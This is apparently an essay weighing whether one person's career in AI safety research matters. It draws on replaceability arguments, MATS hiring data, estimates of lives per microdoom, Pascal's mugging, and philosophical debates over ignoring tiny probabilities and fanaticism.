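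But some displaced candidates will leave the field. If *s* is the share who find another safety job, each link in the chain is *spr* times the one before, and the series adds up to:

(1 − *pr*) ÷ (1 − *spr*)

| Chance that someone else fills the post | Their productivity relative to yours | Effect if displaced people leave the field | Effect if half of them stay | Effect if all of them stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
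| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

What happens to the people you displace can matter more than how good they are. In the podcast, Arden Koehler raised the worst case for a new recruit, in which the world has only a hundred openings for excellent safety work and you take the last one, leaving the person you displace with nowhere comparable to go. Todd agreed that this would make you more replaceable, but noted that the displaced person could still earn money and donate some of it.

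Even so, the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. It reduces the logarithmic model's 16 microdooms to 7 if the factor is 0.44, or to 1.6 if it is 0.10, but the published estimates differ by much more than that. Todd made a similar point in the podcast. He guessed that the adjustment for supply and demand was about one half on average, and thought people would do better to spend their time considering how good the organisation is and how well they fit the job.

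### How far the best candidate stands out

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses randomly generated applicants in a spreadsheet to test the common assumption that, when hundreds of people apply for a job, there must be someone else who could do it almost as well as the person hired. The result depends on how ability varies among applicants.

If productivity follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best and second-best applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations. If the average applicant scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15, the best of a hundred applicants will typically score about 138 and the runner-up about 132, so the runner-up is 96% as productive. But productivity may follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people achieve little and a few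 achieve a great deal, as with citations of academic papers. In the spreadsheet's log-normal version, the gap between the top two grows with the pool, because a larger pool is more likely to contain somebody exceptional.

80,000 Hours concludes that more competition can make the top candidate *less* replaceable. This is true of the absolute gap between the winner and the runner-up, but not of the ratio *r*. If the logarithm of productivity has a standard deviation of 1, the runner-up is typically 70% to 80% as productive as the winner whether a hundred people apply or a thousand, and the ratio rises slightly with the size of the pool. The absolute gap grows because the winner of a larger pool tends to be much more productive, so a similar percentage shortfall is a larger loss. But for a candidate who already knows how productive they would be, extra applicants only make a close substitute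 more likely.

The model has other limits, most of which 80,000 Hours acknowledges. People who would be terrible at a job seldom apply, and people far too good for it apply for more senior ones, so real applicants may differ less than the model assumes. When an employer hires several people at once, the gap between the last person hired and the first person rejected also shrinks. In the log-normal version, the difference between the tenth- and eleventh-best applicants is a twentieth of the difference between the top two. Employers also make mistakes, and when the model's employer misjudged each applicant by a random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.2, the advantage of picking the apparent favourite fell.

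Data from MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, suggest that such mistakes are common. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what selectors knew about fellows with the ratings mentors later gave them. In three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows, information in their applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These figures probably understate how well MATS can judge its whole applicant pool, since it has no ratings for the people it rejected. But they suggest that among candidates good enough to be admitted, selectors' order of preference only weakly predicts who will do best. Someone who narrowly gets a place may therefore not do much better than the next person on the list would have.

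### What the applicant figures show

*AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), an essay by one of the people who run MATS, reports that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8 times a year, while the number of researchers who went to work in the field was growing only 1.25 times a year. Hazem, who counted only 30% of the newcomer's output to allow for replacement, takes the difference as a sign that someone equally good might not otherwise fill the role.

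The growth rates more naturally suggest that a suitable replacement is becoming easier to find, because there are more applicants for each job. If the number of applicants grows by 80% a year and the number of working researchers by 25%, the number of applicants for each new researcher rises by 44% a year and doubles in a little under two years. Hazem's opposite reading needs a further assumption, that the field grows slowly because few applicants are good enough. Good candidates would then be scarce even with many people applying. The growth rates fit both explanations, so we need other evidence to decide between them.

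Some of it favours the long queue. In the comments on the essay, its author reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026. Out of 2,203 applicants, 804 reached the final stage, at least one research group ranked 189, and 126 received offers. The other 63 went on a waiting list, so MATS had one acceptable reserve for every two people it chose. If a fellow with an offer had declined, someone would very probably have taken the place. (The acceptance rate of 5.7% was slightly higher than the year before, so the competition does not increase every year.)

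Jobs also attract many applicants. The forum post *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* reports that its writer applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism in the first half of 2025, and that each had hundreds of candidates and one had more than 1,200. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) hired 2.4% of applicants for its core roles. It hired nobody for six other openings, but five of those were general calls for expressions of interest, so they are weak evidence that ordinary jobs stay unfilled.

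However, not every applicant could fill the job instead. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that many organisations could not take on the juniors who wanted to join, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore choose people who can work with little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. Hiring standards are also rising, because experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools than beginners, who tend to accept bad code from them.

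Both explanations are therefore right, but about different people. A new graduate competes for a limited supply of supervised places. If the graduate declines, another beginner will probably take the place, and if the graduate accepts, the displaced beginner may find nothing else in the field. In the table's terms, *p* is high and *s* is low, so the effect is near the bottom of the range. Hazem is in this position, and 30% looks generous. If a senior researcher can supervise three beginners who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the researcher adds their work as well, and the total effect may be more than the researcher's own output.

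By some measures, even senior people are not scarce. Applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2 times a year, and MATS accepted all of them in 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2026 programme. People disagree about how many of the rejected applicants could have done useful work. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment. The essay's author replied that the complaint concerned two people, who did important work but lost out in a difficult decision. Another commenter thought that the typical fellow had got worse with each cohort and that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The author replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. If the critics are right, someone who understands the risk well may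 be harder to replace than the number of applicants suggests, because few of those applicants understand it as well.

An experienced machine learning engineer, like the one who asked the original question, falls between the graduate and the senior researcher. According to the interviews, putting safety techniques into commercial AI systems takes senior engineering skills, which people usually acquire over years in industry. However, the large AI companies mostly fill jobs doing this work with their own engineers.

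People who start organisations are even harder to replace. One commenter on the essay pointed out that if an ordinary employee hadn't taken the job, a reasonably good substitute would have, but without its founder, an organisation and its jobs might never have existed.

### The case for the well-paid job, and a retraction

The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with Todd, used replaceability to argue for choosing a well-paid career. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned this one down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save nine, which makes Sophie's real contribution one life a week. But if Sophie earned a high salary and gave most of it away, a replacement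 in that job probably would not make the same donations.

MacAskill concludes that it is typically ethically better to earn and donate through a harmless, well-paid career than to work for a charity (the Weak Claim). He also concludes that this is often true even of morally controversial careers, such as jobs with oil companies or arms manufacturers, if they pay much better than the harmless ones (the Strong Claim).

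Replaceability matters less than Sophie's example of ten lives and nine suggests. MacAskill estimates, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate does 40 times as much good by donating as by working for a charity. The donations pay for two charity workers, their charity is ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, and half of the graduate's own charity work would have happened anyway. Only the last factor, which doubles the estimate, comes from replaceability.

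MacAskill also addressed a narrower question than the small-impact argument does. He set out to rank careers for people who want to help others, leaving aside what anyone has a duty to do. His philanthropist gives away two-thirds of a $150,000 salary, and he warns against confusing such a person with someone who joins the same company for selfish reasons. The paper therefore gives little support to someone who chooses a job mainly for its comfort and pay.

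80,000 Hours used the replaceability argument in its early years. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd wrote that the organisation had sometimes implied that a worker's direct effect is typically close to zero, and had partly defended harmful jobs on those grounds. Todd apologised because this mistake might have put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours.

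Replaceability makes your true effect smaller than it looks, but not necessarily small, since half of a large benefit or harm is still large. How much smaller depends on what would happen if you didn't take the job, and Todd suggested asking the employer. An applicant for a safety job could ask whether the organisation has a second candidate it would be happy to hire. Todd still thought replaceability was an argument for earning to give, but called it a relatively weak one.

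In the podcast conversation five years later, Todd gave examples that show why a general rule is hard to find. A professional body limits the number of barristers in England and Wales, he said, so a new one mostly takes a place from somebody else. A fast-growing start-up may hire everyone above a certain standard, in which case each new employee adds one person to the staff until the company reaches its full size. In 2020 Todd said technical AI safety was like the start-up, because anyone good enough could usually find a job. The MATS figures suggest that this is no longer true of beginners.

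### When the preferred job adds to the risk

The discussion so far has treated the well-paid alternative as harmless, but it could add to AI risk. Blockchain, the engineer's first choice, would add little or nothing. But the LessWrong commenter also advised applying for AI jobs and taking the best-paid offer, which could easily be at a company that builds advanced AI. Someone who believes that such systems may destroy humanity would then be helping to build them.

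In an online discussion about earning to give, one person said that someone who wanted to earn money to donate would be unwise to go into distributed systems or cryptography, because people with similar skills were earning much more in AI. Another replied that those two fields were much less likely to increase existential risk, and objected to sending people who want to help the world into its most dangerous industry without a plan for making things go better. The second person guessed that it would be worth paying people to stop working in AI, and so thought that taking even a well-paid AI job did harm on balance.

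The objector was concerned about the best-paid AI jobs, because people in them either improve the most advanced systems directly or make AI more profitable, which brings in more investment and talent. On this view, the AI jobs with the highest salaries tend to be the most dangerous. The objector thought that much ordinary AI work did little harm, and that a careful person could find a job in AI that made no real difference to the arrival of AGI. The first person had taken "cryptography" to mean the study of codes, when it referred to the cryptocurrency business. They still guessed that AI paid better, but no longer held the view strongly.

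Neither side mentioned replaceability, though both positions depend on it. Paying an engineer to leave an AI company achieves little if the company hires an equally good engineer the next week. Taking the job does little harm if someone just as good would have taken it. A person who dismisses the good they could do in a safety job because they are replaceable can, without inconsistency, dismiss the harm they would do in an AI job for the same reason.

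However, the two discounts may not be equal. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the leading AI companies have recently doubled or tripled in size each year. If a company grows that fast because it hires everyone who meets its standard, it has no runner-up waiting, and a new engineer adds nearly a whole engineer's work. If it has many excellent applicants for a fixed number of posts, the engineer adds much less. A junior safety post with a waiting list is more like the barristers' profession. So the engineer may be easy to replace in the job that would reduce the risk and hard to replace in the one that would increase it, which is the reverse of what the small-impact argument requires.

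Nobody has measured how much harm one such engineer does, but a rough comparison is possible. The four AI companies that Glass.ai studied have more than 11,000 employees. Suppose their work raises existential risk by 10 percentage points. Each employee then adds about 9 microdooms on average, or 4.5 after applying a replaceability factor of one half. The safety job in the earlier example averts about 7. On these assumptions, the gap between the two jobs is about 11.5 microdooms, much more than the safety job's benefit alone.

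The 10 points are invented and may be much too high. Pre-emption can apply to whole companies as well as to workers. Venkatesh gives the example of the clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose its orders to a harsher rival. If one AI company slowed down and its competitors quickly caught up, its employees' contribution to the risk would be smaller than the company's size suggests. The average could also overstate what one more engineer adds, for the same reason it does with safety researchers.

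People who start out concerned about AI can end up making it more capable. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The person the commenter most clearly influenced came to a workshop with little interest in AI safety and left determined to work on it. A few months later, this person quit a job outside machine learning to make more capable systems at OpenAI.

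### Whether a replacement excuses the harm

If the harm really would happen anyway, someone who judges acts only by their consequences has no objection to George taking the job, other things being equal. Venkatesh is sympathetic to this theory but sees that as a problem for it, because we want to be able to condemn taking part in such things. 80,000 Hours argues in its 2015 article that if a hitman is about to shoot somebody, it is still wrong for you to shoot the victim a moment earlier. It says most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming a person even if someone else would otherwise do it. Harmful work can also have further consequences, such as damaging your character and reputation and encouraging others to do the same.

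MacAskill agrees about hitmen but thinks that many controversial jobs are different. He gives the example of an engineer at an oil company who donates a large part of their salary. If the engineer causes no more emissions than a replacement would have, nobody is worse off and the recipients of the donations are better off. Well-informed victims of climate change would therefore want the engineer to take the job. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that if working for an evil enterprise were always wrong, it would be hard to explain why people admire Schindler.

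The argument requires the employee to do no more harm than the replacement would, which an AI engineer may find hard. Schindler met this condition by deliberately running the factories badly. A company pays a high salary to the engineer it expects to be most productive. Where productive work means more powerful systems, a better engineer adds more to the risk than the runner-up would have, so the people at risk would have reason to prefer the runner-up. An engineer could avoid this by working slowly or choosing less dangerous projects, but probably not for long without losing the salary that made the job attractive.

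MacAskill argues that the job can be the better choice even when the employee does at least as much harm as a replacement would, if the harm is an unintended side effect and the donations do *much* more good. He compares this to bombing an ammunition factory to shorten a war, knowing that some civilians will die. Saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100, so a donation that only matched the harm would not be enough. Someone who gives away "some amount" of a salary from an AI company would need to show that the amount is large enough.

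A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, written in response to MacAskill, cites Allen, a veteran of more than thirty years on Wall Street. Asked how much the people who turned mortgages into tradable securities would have to give to charity to undo the damage, Allen said it was more than they had ever made. Allen was judging the industry as a whole, and a single trader could reply that the crash would have happened without them. Even so, the answer shows that a high salary may not be enough to make up for the harm done in earning it.

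Williams also had an objection to George's taking the job that does not depend on the size of the harm. George is deeply opposed to chemical weapons, so working on them would go against his commitments. MacAskill grants this about George but denies that it holds for everyone in a controversial job. Some people have no commitment against the work. Others would serve their deepest commitment by doing it, as Friedrich Engels did when he supported Karl Marx by working for a capitalist firm he hated. An engineer who fears extinction by AI does have a relevant commitment, so they cannot use the first defence. They can compare themselves to Engels only to the extent that they take the job for the sake of the cause. If they take it for the remote work and the pay, they are closer to George.

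## Whether a very small chance of preventing catastrophe gives a reason to act

Premise 1 is true even on a generous estimate of one career's effect, because the career will almost certainly change nothing. Premise 2 says that, if so, AI risk gives a person no weighty reason to prefer one job to another. If a career has a tiny chance of producing a very large result, whether premise 2 is true depends on how large the result is and on whether a chance can be too small to count.

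### What a microdoom is worth in lives

About eight billion people are alive today, so someone who averts one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe) saves about 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone. This figure counts only people now alive, so it does not depend on any view about the value of future generations. It would be lower for a permanent collapse that left survivors.

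At 8,000 lives per microdoom, the logarithmic model's estimate of 16 microdooms equals 128,000 lives. Hazem's published estimate equals about 300 lives, and the lowest estimate, a hundredth of a microdoom, equals 80. Replaceability could reduce these figures by 90%, and the chance of doing harm could reduce them further.

A paramedic who was certain to save 80 people over a career would have a strong reason to choose that job, and so would one who was certain to save eight. Anyone who defends premise 2 must say that a one-in-100-million chance of saving eight billion people is a much weaker reason than the certainty of saving 80, even though the expected number of lives saved is the same.

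### Counting people who do not exist yet

The stakes are much larger if future people count as well. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom described what he called a conservative scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Averting a hundredth of a microdoom would then save an expected 100 million lives instead of 80, which would outweigh any ordinary reason for preferring a job.

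In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such figures are far too high. Bostrom's future has to last for ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A safety researcher may be able to lower the risk over the next few decades but has little influence on the risk in the year 50,000.

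Thorstad's second objection is that people who survive one danger still face the others. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected number of further centuries that humanity survives is then (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which is 4 if *r* is 20% and 99 if *r* is 1%. Preventing one catastrophe therefore gains less time before the next if the risk will stay high in later centuries, even though people often argue that the risk is high to show that reducing it matters.

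Finally, Thorstad objects that forecasters of vast populations consider how many people a planet could hold rather than how many children people will have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in most rich countries it has for decades been too low to sustain the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the rate settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity off.

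The value of a microdoom varies accordingly:

| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected lives per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future births, if fertility settles at 1.66 | 20–30 billion | 20,000–30,000 |
| Future people, 10 billion per century, 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 40,000 |
| Future people, 10 billion per century, 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 million |
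| Future people in Bostrom's scenario | 10^16 | 10 billion |

The usual reply to Thorstad is that the risk may not stay the same. A commenter on Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of blog posts based on the paper, imagined ten centuries with a 10% risk in each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century, perhaps because people had settled other planets. With Bostrom's billion people, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would then be worth about 390 million lives. The commenter gave this scenario only a 5% chance of being roughly right, but that still leaves an expected value of nearly 20 million lives.

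*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) extends this reply. If there is a 10% chance that humanity can ever make itself almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that it gets that far without another disaster, the value of preventing extinction now is divided by 100. That hardly matters if the future might hold 10^52 people. One reader answered that the case for reducing the risk then needs extra assumptions, chiefly that some powerful technology will remove nearly all other dangers. The reader added that many people who accept the simpler case will reject these assumptions. In the EA Forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, another reader complained that Thorstad had found no mistake in anyone's moral mathematics, only debatable assumptions about future risk and population.

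That complaint seems fair, but the assumptions determine whether a microdoom is worth tens of thousands of lives or billions. Counting future people can also reverse a comparison between causes. According to a *Summary* of her paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen estimates that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 billion, while the same sum spent on malaria nets saves 2.5 lives. If only people now alive count, the AI safety spending saves just 0.8 lives in expectation. On her figures, it saves more than the nets if humanity lasts another 265 years. But premise 2 requires only that there be a weighty reason, and the present population is enough for that.

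### Pascal's mugging

The calculation looks more like a trick as the number of people at stake grows. Pascal's mugging is a demand to accept a certain loss for a vanishingly small chance of an enormous gain. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth, the offer is worth an expected 100 happy days, which is more than he would lose with the wallet. If Pascal is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more days.

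Critics of AI safety work sometimes call it a Pascal's mugging. Defenders often answer that it can't be, because the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. An April 2026 post on the EA Forum and LessWrong argued that both are wrong, using a story about a coin. At the end of time God will flip the coin, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he can, but he reminds you that the result affects ten bajillion people. When you say that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

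His reply is true but irrelevant, because the decision depends on the probability that handing over the wallet changes the result, and the chance of hell barely affects that probability. Similarly, a person who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone has not yet shown that one more safety researcher would make any difference.

The writer thought that the probability that *you* avert the catastrophe is high enough to act on, because the outcome is still unsettled and you are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But those short chains of acquaintances are weak evidence of influence. If nearly everyone is within a few steps of a president, the average person's share of influence over the president must be minute. The estimates of what one career does are rough, but they are a better guide. Even the lowest, one chance in 100 million, is 100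 million times the probability Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise.

Some readers defended the people who answer that the risk is high. One said that these people are usually talking about what governments should do, and that nobody doubts a government could reduce a large risk if it tried. The writer agreed but replied that an individual worried about their own career must also assume that *they* can reduce the risk, and that this assumption is too doubtful to leave unstated. Another reader pointed out that many actions with tiny effects can together have a large effect.

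A more damaging reply was that the stranger can only help or do nothing, while a person who works on AI safety might also cause the catastrophe. The writer agreed that the calculation must include this risk. As with the estimates of net harm, if the person is as likely to cause the catastrophe as to prevent it, the whole benefit is cancelled.

This helps explain what is wrong with the mugger's offer. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan suggest that Pascal can discount the promised reward if refusing is just as likely to bring him an equally great one. For instance, there could be another magician who rewards people for keeping their wallets. Pascal has no reason to favour the magician in front of him over that one.

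A safety career is in the same position only if there is no more reason to expect it to help than to harm. This condition isn't met for someone who thinks the work is twice as likely to help as to harm. Someone who thinks nobody can tell which is more likely does have grounds for premise 2, but those grounds don't depend on the effect being small. A large effect would give no more reason to act than a small one if nobody knew whether it would help or harm.

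### Risks of one in a million

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues that people regularly act on chances of around one in a million and are right to. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the plan would probably cope if an engine did fail, so making the plan lowers the chance of a crash by much less than one in a million, but nobody thinks it is irrational to plan for such a small chance.

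Astronomers also search for asteroids on course to hit Earth, although Lewis puts the chance of a strike by a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. Lewis allows that such precautions may sometimes cost more than they are worth. But a critic has to show this by comparing the costs with the benefits, and can't just call the probability small.

Lewis suggests a cautious threshold: nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is at least one in a million. He thinks a chance of one in 10 billion might reasonably cause concern. The logarithmic model's estimates are above one in a million. Hazem's published estimate and the lowest estimate are between the two figures, where Lewis leaves the matter open.

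AI safety is more like asteroid defence than aviation safety. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a precaution that lowers the chance of a crash by one in ten million per flight will prevent crashes over the years. People who work in aviation safety can also count crashes and learn which precautions work. Astronomers and AI safety researchers have no such record, and nearly all of them will retire without knowing whether they made any difference.

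How much a person must give up to act on the chance also matters. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have compared work on existential risk to wearing a seatbelt, which people do even though the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay from 2025, objects that wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so it says little about what people should sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance. That is a good objection, but some astronomers spend their whole careers on the unlikely threat of an asteroid impact. A safety job is also not always a great sacrifice, as the engineer's remote-work listings suggested. When two jobs differ less in pay and comfort, a smaller chance can justify choosing the less attractive one.

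Several of Lewis's readers made a different objection, which was that the probabilities in his examples rest on evidence. Engineers have records of engine failures and astronomers have records of impacts. One reader argued that with evidence this good, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction would be worth acting on. What makes a probability suspect, on this view, is that somebody has more or less made it up. Another said that to estimate the effect of a year of AI safety research they would have to multiply about five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 100,000. (If the errors were independent they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be nearer 170.)

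Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* similarly argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that people then sometimes have good reason to treat the probability as zero.

Lewis accepts that outlandish claims deserve a discount, possibly of several orders of magnitude, but thinks people should take the discounted number seriously. This seems right. If the estimate of 16 microdooms has only a 1% chance of being correct, and the career otherwise does nothing, the expected effect is 0.16 microdooms, or 1,280 lives. Evidence too coarse to show that the chance is one in a million is usually also too coarse to show that it is one in a trillion, which is about what premise 2 would need if it relied on expected lives alone. Uncertainty about whether the work does good or harm helps the small-impact argument much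 more.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A defender of premise 2 can accept this arithmetic and still say that chances below a certain size do not count. Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because those who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and near death for nothing.

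The rule needs a cut-off, and proposals differ enormously. Kosonen lists three in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about her research. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, but lets people set their own cut-off within reason.

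Under Buffon's cut-off, a career that averts 49 microdooms counts for nothing. Condorcet's cut-off is about 7 microdooms, so it excludes Hazem's estimate but not the logarithmic model's 16. Monton's excludes none of the published estimates, the lowest of which is 20 million times as high as his cut-off, but it excludes the one-in-10-quadrillion chance in Bostrom's mugger case. Someone who wants a cut-off only to exclude cases like the mugger's can therefore adopt one as low as Monton's without weakening the case for AI safety work.

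### Dividing a career into weeks

A higher cut-off would protect premise 2, but whether a risk falls below it would depend on how finely one divides up acts and risks. Buffon's 56-year-old may ignore today's one-in-10,000 chance of death, but over a year these daily chances add up to about 3.6%, which is a good reason to make a will.

Lewis gives a similar example. From British injury figures, he estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A follower of Buffon could ignore that risk every time. But someone who crossed this way every day for 70 years would have an almost one in five chance of serious injury.

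Suppose that the cut-off is one in a million and that ten years in AI safety would avert five microdooms, spread evenly. A person who decides once, for all ten years, has a five-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe, so AI risk counts in their decision. A person who decides again each year has a one-in-two-million chance each time, so AI risk never counts and they leave at the first opportunity. Both people are considering the same work with the same effects, so it is hard to see why their reasons to do it should differ.

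Risks can be divided in the same way. Kosonen observes that the chance of a pandemic ending humanity between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055 is tiny, as is the chance for the following hour. A person who ignored the risk in each hour because it was tiny would ignore the whole risk.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes fixing this by judging a policy by its total effect before applying the cut-off for small probabilities. A driver should consider a lifetime of wearing a seatbelt, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, and a job-seeker should presumably consider the whole career. One commenter agreed that a person can combine their own choices this way, because someone who talks themselves out of wearing a seatbelt today will probably do so again tomorrow, but doubted that they can also count other people's choices. The essay argues that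 even with a cut-off, there is still a case for spending much more on protecting the future. It would ignore a one in 10^20 chance that a researcher's work prevents extinction, but that is far below any published estimate for a safety career.

Another repair, called tail discounting, ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, and only where their combined probability is tiny. This does not support premise 2. If extinction has a 10% chance, it is not in the tail, so reducing that chance to 9.9999% counts in full. Tail discounting even implies that you should pay the stranger who promises to fix God's coin, because heaven and hell each have a 50% chance and so are not in the tail.

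Premise 2 instead requires ignoring the situations in which your own choice matters. Kosonen describes three possibilities: the catastrophe happens whatever you do, it doesn't happen whatever you do, or it depends on you. Under the rule, you disregard the third possibility if it is improbable enough. She thinks this is the strongest objection to work on existential risk that comes from discounting small probabilities, but that the rule has serious faults. Some versions produce circular preferences, and others fail to rank one option above another even when it is at least as good in every situation and better in some.

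### The price of every option

No rule for small probabilities avoids all such faults. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show this with a story about a dying person whom God has granted one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange that year for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and dies shortly afterwards.

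There are three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, every trade in the series is worth making, so a minute chance of a vast payoff is better than a certain good one. On a *timid* theory, at least one trade is not worth making, even though it offers vastly more for a trivial loss of probability. The third response is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

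Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept. Timidity can have strange results even with ordinary probabilities. If the value of extra life has an upper limit, and ten billion happy years come very close to it, then a coin toss between ten billion happy years and one hour of misery can be better than a coin toss between 10^80 happy years and two hours of misery. On a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, is worth more than any finite good.

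Wilkinson (2020) argues for the reckless side in *In defense of fanaticism*. His main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria and giving it to speculative research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems absurd, but he distrusts this intuition because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

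Monton argues that life is too short to repeat long-shot gambles with good expected value often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses. Wilkinson replies that this may be right about your own welfare, but how well the world goes depends on the gambles of countless people, and some of those long shots will succeed. This reply works less well for AI safety considered alone. Ten thousand safety researchers are all trying to affect the same event, which will turn out one way for all of them, so they are not taking ten thousand separate gambles. Wilkinson's reply therefore depends on people taking long shots on many different problems.

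Wilkinson concedes that someone might reject his version of the devil's series by refusing one of the trades, and might find that easy to accept. His later arguments aim to show that his opponents must also accept less plausible implications, such as letting their choices depend on events they cannot affect, like what happened in ancient Egypt. Tarsney also concludes in *Against anti‐fanaticism* (2024) that the intuition against such gambles is untenable in its general form.

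A person can choose a job without settling this dispute. The devil's probabilities fall below one in a million after about 13,800 trades and below Monton's cut-off after about 35,200. Somebody who refuses at the second point is timid and has to accept the drawbacks that Beckstead and Thomas describe, but will still give weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people. A cut-off would support premise 2 only if they refused thousands of trades earlier, at odds that pilots and astronomers already take seriously.

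## How small contributions add up when many people choose

Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is rarely the only person in that position. Thousands of engineers could move into AI safety work, and premise 2 applies to all of them. If one engineer's tiny chance gives no weighty reason to take a safety job, neither does anyone else's. The central objection to the premise is that if many people's contributions matter together, they cannot all count for nothing individually.

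### An unknown threshold

Suppose an AI catastrophe will happen unless enough people work on preventing it. The number needed is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000. The first person to join creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, because one person might be enough. Each additional person adds another 1 in 10,000, so once 1,000 people have joined, the chance of success is 10%.

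Each of the 1,000 can truthfully say that their own work will almost certainly change nothing, so premise 1 is true of them all. But if they all treat a 1-in-10,000 chance as negligible and take different jobs, the whole ten-percentage-point reduction in risk is lost. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives, or 800,000 for each person who took a different job.

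The numbers are convenient, but the reasoning is general. Write P(n) for the chance of success with n contributors. Then:

P(1,000) − P(0) = [P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(1,000) − P(999)]

Each bracket is what one more person adds. Everything on the right cancels except P(1,000) and P(0), so the brackets add up to the difference the whole group makes. If the group does make a difference, at least some of its members add something, and the average addition is the total divided by the size of the group.

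People's contributions need not be equal. In the logarithmic model of AI safety careers, they shrink as the field grows, and the 351st person adds only about a sixth of the average. Someone who accepts that safety work as a whole lowers the risk can therefore still argue that their own contribution would be unusually small, but they would need evidence about where they come in the order of people joining the field. Showing that their contribution is tiny compared with the total doesn't help, because the same is true of everyone's.

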